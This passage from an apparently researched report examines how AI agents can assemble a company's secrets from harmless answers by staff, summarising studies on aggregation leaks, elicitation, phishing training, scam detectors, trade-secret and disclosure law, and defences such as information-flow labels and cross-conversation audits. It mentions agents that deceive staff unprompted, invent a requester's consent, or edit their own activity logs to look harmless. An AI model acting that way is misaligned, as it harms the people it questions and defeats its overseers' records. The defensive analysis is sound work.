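Referrals help the agent because it no longer has to choose at random whom to ask. If 5% of employees know a missing fact and a referral makes the next person four times as likely to know it, each conversation has a 20% chance of reaching someone who does, and the agent succeeds within 30 conversations 98% of the time. The simulation by Zuin and colleagues does not confirm this, because its 94.9% recall figure counted column names that the agent already had.

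The agent is less likely to collect every fragment when employees hold back. If only half of the people who know a fact mention it, a fact known to 20% of employees comes up as often as one that 10% know and always mention. With 15 conversations, the chance of a full set falls from 49% to 1%, and with 30 it falls from 98% to 42%. However, an agent that can hold 60 conversations still has a 96% chance.

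### Experiments in which AI agents hold the pieces

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested aggregation on AI agents rather than employees. Across 119 scenarios, several defending agents each held a small table that was not sensitive on its own, such as one matching customer numbers to names. An attacking agent questioned the defenders one at a time and combined their answers, sometimes to reach a sensitive conclusion and sometimes a harmless one. In one scenario, it combined records of flights, payments, personal details and approvals to identify an employee who had flown to Honolulu on a company voucher.

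The attacker started with a correct plan of whom to ask and for what, so it did not have to find the right people. The researchers intended this as an approximate upper limit on leakage. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of sensitive conclusions that the defenders blocked, then the percentage of harmless tasks that still succeeded.

| How the defenders decided | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
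|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Plus an estimate of what the questioner already knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| List and past questions, with one defender voting several times | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| List and all defenders' histories, with a joint vote | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

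When Qwen and Gemini defended with step-by-step reasoning alone, the attacker reached the sensitive conclusion about two-thirds of the time. It succeeded equally often on the harmless tasks, so these defenders were not distinguishing sensitive tasks from harmless ones. A list of dangerous combinations and a record of past questions helped GPT-5 a lot but barely helped the other two.

Estimating the questioner's knowledge blocked nearly every attack but also stopped more harmless work. In the joint vote, a single defender could block an answer, yet harmless tasks succeeded about as often as under plain reasoning. Patil and colleagues consider the joint vote the best balance between security and usefulness. But when the percentages of attacks blocked and harmless tasks completed are averaged, it came first only with Gemini and trailed the leader by less than a point with the other two models.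 About a third of harmless tasks failed even without a strong defence, so some failures had little to do with caution.

These percentages don't show how often an engineer would refuse a question, because people lack some of the advantages these defenders had. The quality engineer at the pump company does not see what the assistant asked the accounts clerk. Every method except plain reasoning also relied on a list of sensitive combinations, and a company that gave its staff such a list could reveal the secret. Five employees who learned that nobody should discuss pallets, part numbers and the motor contract with the same person would probably guess why.

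This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. Qiao and colleagues gave six AI models 1,000 ordinary tasks, each of which drew on two to five sources such as a calendar or a bank statement. In their example, an agent preparing an expense report connects a lunch, a contact who recruits for a competitor and a search about non-compete clauses, then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for a job. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Written instructions to protect privacy helped only slightly. The researchers designed every task so that its sources together pointed to a sensitive conclusion, so everyday rates would be lower. Still, the pump company's assistant might include the supplier change in a routine report even though its operator had never asked about it.

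Checking each answer separately can miss a leak entirely. Suppose one employee knows that the company chose the bidder code-named Heron, and another knows which factory Heron is but not whether it won. Either employee's answer alone leaves the agent as uncertain about the winner as before, but the two together identify it.

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) study limits on how much each agent in a chain can leak. Each agent has private information and passes its output to the next, and an adversary sees only the final output. They measure leakage as mutual information, the amount by which seeing an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. They prove that if each of N agents reveals at most ε about its own secret, the whole chain reveals at most (2^N − 1)ε, which is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Limiting each agent's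 leakage therefore bounds the total, but too loosely to be reassuring.

Measured leakage grew much more slowly than this worst case. On medical questions, one model's average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, roughly doubling while the bound grew tenfold. Training that penalised each agent for revealing its own secret cut the five-agent figure to 0.14, and the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 87% to 81%. So controls on individual agents can work well, even though they guarantee little about the system as a whole. The proof assumes that the agents' secrets are unrelated, but the pump company's five facts all follow from one decision, and a single agent collects them directly instead of receiving them through a chain.

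### Conclusions and know-how that nobody stated

An agent can also use sources in which people have hidden the important part. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who posts a conference acceptance email with the identifying details covered and says it is for their first paper. Another post mentions food near campus and shows the city. An agent can identify the researcher by comparing both posts with the conference's public list of papers, authors and institutions, although neither post names them.

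Skill is harder to infer, since experts often cannot explain what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could extract it from examples. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 written exchanges between maths tutors and young pupils. Each exchange ended with a pupil's mistake and came with a novice's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The model wrote out the steps that expert teachers seemed to follow, and the researchers compared these with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

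In an online experiment, groups of about 90 novices responded to pupils' mistakes after reading one version of the guidance or none. A model scored the replies from 0 to 10. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the interview-based framework and disappeared (−0.09) with the model's guidance. The scores agreed fairly well with those given by experienced human tutors.

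The model's guidance made the novices' replies more caring than the interview-based framework did, but not significantly more useful. One of its steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. That step is easy to follow, and the interview-based framework mentioned it only as one option among many. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tutoring tips from a college website did about as well overall as the model's guidance, although the model's guidance was better on usefulness. The method also needed more than a handful of examples, and it failed with an older, weaker model.

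This lets an agent collect more from a company than the relational knowledge that employees could describe if asked. From a record of how people work, it may also be able to recover some of Collins's unrecognised knowledge, which they use without realising that it matters. A pump company's support engineers, for example, might not be able to say how they diagnose a failing seal, but an agent might be able to work it out from several hundred of their replies to customers, without interviewing anyone. Tutoring by text suits the method unusually well, however, because the transcript contains the expert's whole performance. A transcript of a conversation about the sapphire measurement would leave out most of what the Russian scientist did by hand.

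### When the picture is partly wrong

Weak clues can add up to a confident conclusion, and the confidence can be misplaced. Suppose the old motor supplier initially sees a 5% chance of losing the pump company's business this year, and each of the five answers is three times as likely if the company is leaving as if it is staying. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and each answer triples the odds. One answer raises the chance to 14%, and all five raise it to 93%.

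The multiplication works only if the clues are independent. If the old supplier were about to launch its own new motor, that could explain the new pallets, the samples on the test bench and the missing part number all at once. Counting those three answers as one clue lowers the chance to 59%. A model summarising its notes may miss this overlap and report a guess as a finding.

Facts also go out of date. The purchasing team may have visited the town across the border all autumn and then rejected the factory there in January. When answers conflict, an agent can ask again or give more weight to the version it hears most often, but several people repeating the same old rumour would mislead it. Employees may also lie, as some of Zhan and colleagues' volunteers did when chatbots pressed them for personal details.

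*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can reconstruct from fragments. The researchers gave AI agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which mixed invented companies' private documents with public web pages. A second model, acting as a spy, saw only the agents' web searches. When the agent was one small model, the spy recovered private information in 34.0% of cases. Training that agent only to do better research raised the figure to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. Training that also penalised leaks lowered it to 6.5%.

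The spy could make several guesses, and a case counted as a leak if any guess was fully or partly right, with no penalty for wrong ones. A real operator would receive the right and wrong guesses mixed together, without knowing which were right. On the same 100 test cases, the small model's measured leakage was 52.0% instead of 38.3% when a different model acted as both spy and judge. That model may have been a more lenient judge. But if it was better at drawing conclusions, then notes that reveal little today could reveal more when a stronger model reads them later.

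A partly wrong picture can still cause harm if acting on it carries little risk. The old supplier risks little by raising prices or putting other customers first, so it might do so when it is 59% sure that it is losing the contract, without waiting to be 93% sure. It might also be wrong about which factory will replace it and still be right about the date.

Even a false conclusion can do damage. If notes about a warehouse move lead someone to believe that a plant is closing, people may leave their jobs over a decision that nobody made. Errors are also awkward to correct. If a rumour names the wrong motor factory, the pump company can deny that it has chosen that factory, but such a specific denial suggests that it has chosen another.

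## What organisations and staff can do

Once someone has worked out the pump company's plan, the company cannot make it secret again. It has a better chance of protecting the plan earlier, while an agent is still looking for the right people and asking them questions. Much of what a company can do at that stage is old advice for dealing with human spies, and researchers have tested only part of it. Every measure has a drawback, usually that it takes time or makes the company less open.

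### Telling fewer people

Under a need-to-know rule, fewer people know any given fact, so an agent needs many more conversations to find one of them. A *compartment* is a stricter version, in which members of a named group may discuss a project only with one another.

The pump company could have protected the new supplier's name with little trouble. Only the travel bookings pointed to the town with the motor factory, so the purchasing team could have booked its own trips. Hiding the change of supplier would have caused more trouble. The warehouse planner needs the pallet size early to order racking, and the quality engineer needs to see the sample motors to test them. If the company had withheld these facts until March, it would have started the month with the wrong shelves and an untested motor.

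Compartments also prevent unplanned conversations, including the kind that helped Collins's laser builders and Hansen's project teams. The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem in US agencies, criticising their need-to-know culture and calling for a "need-to-share" one. The informal ties that sped up the agent in the simulation by Zuin and colleagues would also help a new engineer with a leaking seal, so a company that discourages them slows both the agent and the engineer.

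The evidence for this conflict is indirect, because none of these studies measured what a company gained or lost by adding compartments. Hansen's work suggests a compromise. Near strangers pass on simple facts more easily than know-how, so a company can restrict dates, names and prices but let its engineers talk about how things work. The pump company's secret also expires in March, and a compartment that lasts a few months does less harm than a permanent one. A firm whose main asset is a manufacturing process has a harder choice, because the know-how it most needs to protect is also what its staff most need to share.

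### Checking who is asking

An employee can stop an agent that poses as a customer or colleague by hanging up and calling back on a number from the company directory. This works even when the employee has noticed nothing wrong. People judge voices badly, so Bhatti and colleagues recommend relying less on human listeners and more on phone systems that verify a caller's identity.

People also underestimate how easily they can be manipulated. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article from a British centre for security research, describes a survey in which 3% of Dutch academics said they would hand their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software at the request of an unknown caller. When a researcher made both requests to employees, 59% handed over the key and 40% installed the software. A rule to call back every time is therefore safer than advice to call back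 when something feels odd.

Language models that play the victim use similar defences. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model tried to defraud another. The targets often asked for proof, stalled or insisted on using a different channel, and the scams succeeded in about 4% of conversations in one language and 5% in the other. These rates are weak evidence about employees, because no conversation ran longer than ten turns and a simulated target has no manager to please.

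Sending every outside question to one named contact is safer, because an employee who defers instead of answering may still point an agent to the right colleague. The contact's job includes asking what the information is for. The contact also sees questions to different departments together, which nobody at the pump company did. This creates a queue, which couriers and customers will resent unless the company lists the routine facts that any employee may give out.

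Staff will not use these measures if they expect to be penalised for being slow. Managers can promise that nobody will be penalised for answering "I'll check and get back to you", even if the caller turns out to be an important customer. In the secretary experiment, stronger warnings cut disclosure, but Figueiredo and colleagues did not vary the penalty for caution, so their results do not show how much such a promise would help.

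Calling back does not help when the assistant is genuine but the wrong person is directing it. The warehouse planner would have to ask the IT department who requested the write-up and who will read it, and IT can answer only if someone has kept a record.

### What training has achieved

Training is meant to change what employees say when an agent contacts them. Researchers have tested it in much larger trials than the other measures, nearly all of them about phishing emails, and the results are discouraging.

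*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees received simulated phishing emails. Those who clicked on the link saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message. The trained groups fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. How recently someone had taken the annual security course made no detectable difference. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

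Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Some watched lectures, some also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until afterwards. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicking or reporting. The control group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the hospital's, but a large one is unlikely. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,773 employees and found that voluntary training after a click made people more likely to fall for later phishing emails. They suggest the training may have given staff a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

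There is some reason to expect training to help even less against elicitation than against phishing. Phishing training teaches people to look for flaws in a message, and it works less well on messages that have few flaws and suit the reader's job. At the hospital, 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on a scale that combines visible flaws with how well the message fits the workplace, and the click rate rose from 7% for the emails rated easiest to spot to 15% for the hardest. A documentation assistant's question about racking has no such flaws and fits the planner's job. The hospital researchers suggested relying on two-factor login and on password managers that work only on the correct site, but these measures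 protect passwords and wouldn't stop an employee from revealing a pallet size in a chat.

Experience with one trick may not protect people against the next either. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the first click also had a effect of its own. That effect was larger when the two emails used similar persuasion, so people were not learning to resist the approach that had just fooled them. Training pages that clearly explained how to report a message largely removed it.

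*Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024) describes an experiment in training people to notice elicitation. Researchers at MITRE divided 72 of its employees into two groups, and both read slides about how people disguise intelligence gathering as professional networking. One group then spent about five weeks receiving practice messages, some malicious and some harmless, with feedback on which ones they should have reported. Over the next twelve months, the researchers sent both groups further messages without telling them that the study was still running.

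| | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages reported | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmless messages reported | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Malicious messages answered | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The effect of the practice lasted a year, which is much better than the phishing trials would suggest. But the practice also doubled the false alarms. People reported malicious messages about 3.0 times as often as harmless ones after practice, and about 3.6 times as often after slides alone, so each report from the practised group was slightly weaker evidence of an attack. Few people in either group replied to a malicious message, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The main gain was therefore that the security team heard about more of the attempts.

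The test was also easier than the pump company's situation. The researchers used only malicious messages that colleagues had rated as unambiguously suspicious in a pilot. The messages came from strangers by email or text, and participants did not have to notice anything during a long, friendly chat. All the participants were volunteers at an organisation that does national security work.

Other evidence on friendly approaches is mixed. In the experiments that CREST describes, an information campaign cut the share of employees who installed a caller's software from 40% to 17%, and the share who gave up their office key from 59% to 37%. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the campaign and the attack. Regular practice may have a longer-lasting effect than a single talk, but none of these studies compared the two directly. Training is most useful for the approaches that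 DCSA wants companies to cover, such as outsiders' offers of paid consultations to experts, because staff can learn to recognise them.

### Pooling odd questions

Pooling staff reports can expose an agent at any step after it starts talking to people, because the company can combine harmless observations just as the agent combines harmless answers. Someone who asks a technical writer about part numbers may be writing a manual, but if the warehouse planner, the quality engineer and the accounts clerk all report questions about motors from the same source in one week, the pattern is worth investigating.

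Staff need a single place to report worrying questions, and reporting one has to take seconds. Each report should record who asked, when, through which channel and about what, but not the answer. Somebody then sorts the reports by questioner and by subject, and looks for one subject coming up in several departments or for questions that go beyond the questioner's stated task. Few people should see the collected reports, because a reader can infer from a list of worrying questions about motors that the company has something to hide about motors.

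Lain and colleagues showed that a large company can run such a scheme for emails. The company gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious messages, and they kept using it throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports on simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees told they had correctly reported a malicious message went on to report more. About two-thirds of the reports were accurate. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to judge by hand. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group, and training did not significantly improve this.

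The US government pools companies' reports of suspicious contacts. DCSA, which oversees security at more than 10,000 firms cleared for classified work, received over 32,000 reports in a year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (Joyce, 2025, *DCSA Director*). The agency uses the reports to identify which technologies, companies and people foreign services are targeting (Air University, *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*). A shared pool like this might reveal a compromised vendor whose assistant was asking similar questions at many firms, since each firm would see only the questions its own staff were asked.

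Most people don't report such approaches, though. For MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, psychologists sent 300 employees of one company up to three LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, each more blatant than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. In March 2022, 57 of MITRE's own staff received a real email from a foreign recruitment programme, and only three told security (MITRE, 2023). The others said they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it.

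Low reporting rates matter less when an agent questions many people. The table shows the chance that at least two people report the agent, assuming everyone it questions is equally likely to report it and decides independently.

| Chance that each person reports | 5 people questioned | 30 people | 130 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 37% |
| 5% | 2% | 45% | 99% |
| 39% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

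At the 5% reporting rate from the real case, at least two people would almost certainly report an agent that questioned 130. The pump company's assistant needed only five answers and would probably have escaped detection. An agent can lower its risk by asking fewer people, but it then learns fewer facts. These rates also come from approaches by suspicious strangers. For a question about pallets from an official tool, even a 1% reporting rate may be optimistic, and two reports about motors will stand out only if they aren't buried among unrelated complaints.

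### Software that reads the conversation

Software might recognise manipulation even when the employee finds the conversation pleasant. Like training, it would interrupt the employee before they answer. Researchers have mostly built such detectors for scams, where the stranger eventually asks for money or account details. In elicitation, the attacker may never make such an obvious request. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) argues against treating the exchange of sensitive information as the main sign of an attack, because attackers often begin by building trust.

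Real transcripts are hard to obtain because they are private, so researchers usually have language models write them. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, generated 3,201 scam conversations between a simulated fraudster and a simulated victim aged 65 to 85. They trained eight models to judge whether the victim in each conversation complied, partly complied or refused. The best model, which weighed the words and word pairs used, was right 72.5% of the time. By the paper's counts, always guessing the most common outcome would have been right about 55% of the time. Every conversation was a scam, so the result does not show that the model can tell a scam from ordinary talk. An audit also changed about half of the original labels.

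Detectors trained on synthetic data also learn from the kinds of manipulation that more compliant models produce, which may differ from what a skilled person does. Lochstampfor and Roy switched to an open Qwen model because Claude's safeguards kept it from playing a convincing scammer, and Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused in the first turn. A detector that relies on terms such as "gift card" and "frozen account" will miss manipulation in a discussion of racking.

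*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested its detector for false alarms on 76 harmless conversations that opened like scams, such as a relative asking for money. The detector wrongly flagged five (6.6%), but with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

This false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate at work. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations a week in which someone asks about another department's work, and five of them are part of an attack. A detector that caught all five and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the rest would raise about 71 alarms, 66 of them false, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

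Results also vary widely between models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested language models that follow conversations turn by turn and warn the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often intervened before the attacker had made the crucial request, while a small Qwen model never intervened. A small Llama model intervened wrongly in at least 19 legitimate conversations, and in another 34 it wrongly identified a broken trust relationship but did not intervene.

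Even a perfect manipulation detector would have missed the pump company's leak, because nobody manipulated the five employees. To catch it, software would have to compare everything one questioner had asked across the company, and would also need a list of the conclusions the company wanted to protect.

### The case against reading staff chat

Software that monitors for elicitation has to read what employees write to each other and to outsiders. Employees have good reasons to object, since work chat contains complaints about managers, news about illness and jokes meant for one person. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It said national courts should ask whether the employer had given notice, how far it had intruded and whether a milder method would have worked.

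Monitoring can also be counterproductive. Employees who know that the company reads their messages may move to private apps, where neither the detector nor colleagues who might report an odd question can see the conversation. Others may stop asking questions outside their team, which would weaken the ties that Hansen's project teams relied on. The system also needs a store of staff conversations, which an intruder could search without questioning anyone.

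Supporters of chat monitoring can reply that many companies already scan email for malware and keep chat records for legal reasons, and that people can lose their jobs over a leak. This is a fair argument for monitoring a small group for a short time, such as people working on a merger who have agreed to it. It is a much weaker argument for reading everyone's chat, because the detectors have done poorly so far. A company could get much of the benefit by examining only what automated accounts ask, without reading conversations between colleagues.

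### Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law

Legal remedies apply mainly after a leak, although the threat of a lawsuit may deter a rival company from using what an agent collects. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, business information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive similarly requires reasonable steps under the circumstances.

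Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. Courts typically look for confidentiality agreements, limits on access, marked documents and some instruction to staff, in proportion to the value of the secret and the size of the firm. The pump company's marked contract and its list of four executives would help its case. Its case would be weaker if it had let any employee set tasks for an assistant that questions everyone, or had sent interview transcripts to a vendor without a confidentiality clause. Measures that make elicitation harder therefore also serve as evidence in a later lawsuit.

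A confidentiality agreement reminds people of their duty and gives the company a claim against someone who breaks it. It does little to prevent disclosures by the five employees, who did not know their answers mattered. An agreement covering everything an employee learns at work would formally cover their answers, but it would not help them recognise what to guard. US labour law also protects the right of most private-sector employees to discuss their pay and conditions, and the Act protects people who confidentially report suspected crimes to the government.

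Whether elicitation is unlawful depends largely on how the operator got the answers. The Act's list of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. An agent that claims to be a colleague to learn a trade secret is therefore likely to be using improper means, and so is a recruiter who offers money for confidential reports. The Act excludes reverse engineering and other lawful ways of acquiring information, so a stranger who asks an honest question and gets an answer has probably done nothing improper, unless he induced someone to break a duty of secrecy.

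An agent with a hidden purpose falls in between. If the pump company's operator already planned to sell the notes, a court could treat the assistant's true but incomplete account of its job as misrepresentation. If he thought of selling them only later, the stronger claim would be that he broke his duty to the company. Courts have sometimes read "improper" broadly. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), a US appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane was improper under Texas law, although the flight broke no rule. EU law is also open-ended, covering conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

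Liability is harder to settle when an agent lies on its own initiative. The Act makes someone liable for acquiring a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it came by improper means. A manager who asked only for a page on motor suppliers might not know that the assistant had invented a purchasing officer's consent to get it. A court would have to decide whether the manager should have checked. Without a record of what the assistant told people, the company would also struggle to prove that the assistant had lied.

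## Limits on the agent and its operator

Instead of relying on staff, a company can build some safeguards into the assistant itself, such as a record of what it tells people. Software applies the same rule in every conversation and doesn't bend it to please a caller. But whoever sets up the agent has to install these safeguards, and an outsider running a freely downloadable model on a private computer will leave them out. Most of them therefore apply only to assistants the company has approved.

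### Telling people who is asking

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. A company that builds its own assistant counts as a provider. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but not this duty. The maximum fine for breaching it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

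The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover agents under Article 50. An agent that contacts people while carrying out a task should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. It should also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". The Commission approved the guidelines in July, to apply once it had formally adopted all the translations. Their official page now describes them as adopted and offers them in nearly every EU language.

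The pump company's assistant might still not have to tell staff that it is an AI. Article 50 makes an exception where this is obvious, and one of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The Commission wants the exception read narrowly, and the example seems to describe a tool that staff consult, not one that approaches them with questions. But if the exception applies, it probably also removes the duty to name the requester, which comes from the same article.

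Article 50 also requires no notice when a person properly reviews an AI's text and sends it themselves. An operator who had a model draft messages and then sent them personally, as the fake consultancies in OpenAI's reports did, could stay within the rule.

In the United States, 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The main disclosure laws do not fit an employee who answers a bot's questions at work. Maine requires a notice only in trade with a consumer (Maine Legislature, *Maine Revised Statutes*, 2025). California forbids hiding that a bot is a bot in order to promote a sale or influence a vote (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). California's law might cover a bot that offers an engineer money for a report, since that is arguably a purchase, but not one that simply asks for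 it. New Jersey's law concerns selling and advertising, and Utah's ordinary rule requires a seller to disclose the AI if the consumer asks, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

A broader duty does not look imminent. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law on automated decisions about consumers, due to take effect in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) last listed a California bill for wider bot disclosure as held in committee in August 2025.

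Even a perfect disclosure law would solve only part of the problem. It would help against agents that rely on posing as people, as the caller in the secretary experiment and the AI partner in the seven-day trust experiment did. But in Zhan and colleagues' trial, everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, and most still answered its personal questions. They did not know what it was collecting, and they would not have learned this from a notice that it was an AI.

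A fuller notice would also include who set the task and who will read the answers. Suppose the sales manager sends the pump company's assistant to purchasing. The assistant would first tell the purchasing officer that it is an AI, that the sales manager wants the write-up, and that the whole sales team can read it. The officer could then judge whether those people should have the information. The software should take the manager's name from the login and the list of readers from the report's permissions, so that neither the manager nor the model can misstate them.

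Honesty about the purpose is harder to ensure, because the manager can type "training for new staff" and no system can check whether that is true. EU data-protection law requires whoever collects personal data to state the purpose, and the European Commission notes that Article 50 of the EU AI Act leaves such duties unchanged. A transcript filed under an employee's name is probably personal data, so the duty would apply, but the manager could still give the same false purpose.

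A full notice helps most when an employee misuses an approved assistant. It also exposes an agent that invents a requester, if software separate from the agent writes the notice. A dishonest vendor or an intruder who controls that software can change the notice, and an outsider can leave it out.

### Permissions that follow the requester

A company can limit what information reaches a requester whatever their stated purpose, since nobody can check that purpose. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often have broader permissions than any one task requires. The pump company's assistant has access to every department, so the sales manager who gives it a task can question every department through it.

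*Information-flow control*, unlike ordinary access control, labels each piece of information, keeps the label when software combines pieces, and restricts where labelled information may go. An assistant's labels would record who gave each answer and who may receive it. The assistant would then share information only with people who could have obtained it by asking the source directly.

At the pump company, this could work as follows:

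1. The sales manager asks for a write-up of purchasing's plans. The software ties the task to the manager's account and permissions, not to the assistant's.
2. The accounts clerk tells the assistant that the motor supplier's contract ends in February. Accounts and purchasing may see contract records, so the software labels the answer with the clerk's name and those two departments.
3. The warehouse planner mentions that motor pallets will change size in March. Suppose that the warehouse, production and purchasing may see such plans. The software labels the answer with those three.
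4. The assistant drafts a sentence that joins the two facts and infers a change of supplier. The sentence's audience is the overlap between the two labels, which is purchasing alone.
5. The sales manager opens the report. Sales is on neither label, so the software leaves out both facts and the inference. Someone in purchasing who opened the same report would see all three.

The rule has to cover the assistant's questions as well as its reports. If it asked the planner whether the new pallets had anything to do with the contract ending in February, it would be telling the warehouse something that only accounts and purchasing are allowed to know. Blocking such questions also makes the assistant worse at drawing out information, since it can no longer use one person's answer to sound well informed to the next.

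The scheme fails if each fact is open to all staff, because the overlap of the audiences is then all staff and the sales manager receives the conclusion. Lahjouji and Colaco find that, of the safeguards they compare, only information-flow control covers both leaks from combining sources and inferences across sessions. At the pump company, it would do so only if someone had added a rule that narrows the audience when particular facts are combined. The rule's author would have to foresee which facts mattered.

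Spoken answers also come without an access label, so the software needs a default audience, such as the quality engineer's own department, which the engineer can widen. A narrow default protects confidential information better but may hide the engineer's advice from a colleague at another site, the kind of reader a documentation assistant should serve.

The reason for judging the recipient as well as the secrecy of the fact comes from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. It holds that passing on information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is passed on. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

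Similarly, the clerk's remark about the contract is appropriate between accounts and purchasing. Passing it to sales changes the recipient, and selling it to the old supplier breaks the terms on which the clerk shared it. Most staff apply need-to-know only when deciding whether to answer, but contextual integrity also applies each time the information is passed on.

Nissenbaum's theory is about personal information, so it applies to a supply contract only by analogy. The theory also does not settle cases without an established norm, such as whether sales may consult the interview with a purchasing officer who left last year. Lahjouji and Colaco describe efforts to collect people's norms and turn them into rules that software can check. A company would have to write its own rules.

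Labels restrain an employee who misuses an approved assistant better than a notice does, because they work even if nobody reads them. If an agent deceives staff without being prompted to, labels also limit what it can pass on, but not what staff tell it. *Sticky policies* extend the idea to other organisations by attaching conditions that stay with the data when it is shared. An honest vendor would follow these conditions, but a dishonest vendor or an intruder could remove them. Neither labels nor sticky policies restrain an outsider who never uses the company's system.

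### Auditing across conversations

Confidentiality labels can miss a sensitive conclusion drawn from facts that aren't confidential, so someone also has to review all of a requester's questions together. The simplest control is to limit how many people the assistant may contact for one task without a manager's approval.

If 5% of staff know each fact and an agent contacts people at random, the earlier formula gives it a 71% chance of finding at least four of five facts in 30 conversations. Limiting it to ten conversations cuts that chance to 9%. But if good referrals gave each person it contacted a 20% chance of knowing each fact, ten conversations would be enough 91% of the time. The pump company's assistant needed only five conversations. A limit therefore mainly stops an agent that asks at random, and a manager can get round it by splitting the work into several tasks or asking a colleague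 to request half of it.

A log of subjects, sorted by requester, would help more. The software could alert a reviewer when one person's tasks have touched a protected subject in, for example, three departments. It would have to log answers as well as questions, because the pump company's assistant asked about racking and travel, and motors came up only in the replies. Few people should be able to read the log, as with staff reports of odd questions, and the agent must not be able to alter it. In the July 2026 incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

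Databases offer a stricter method called *query auditing*. The system records every question a user has asked and refuses a new one if the answer, together with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. In the earlier payroll example, it would give the department's total pay but then refuse to give the total excluding the manager's pay.

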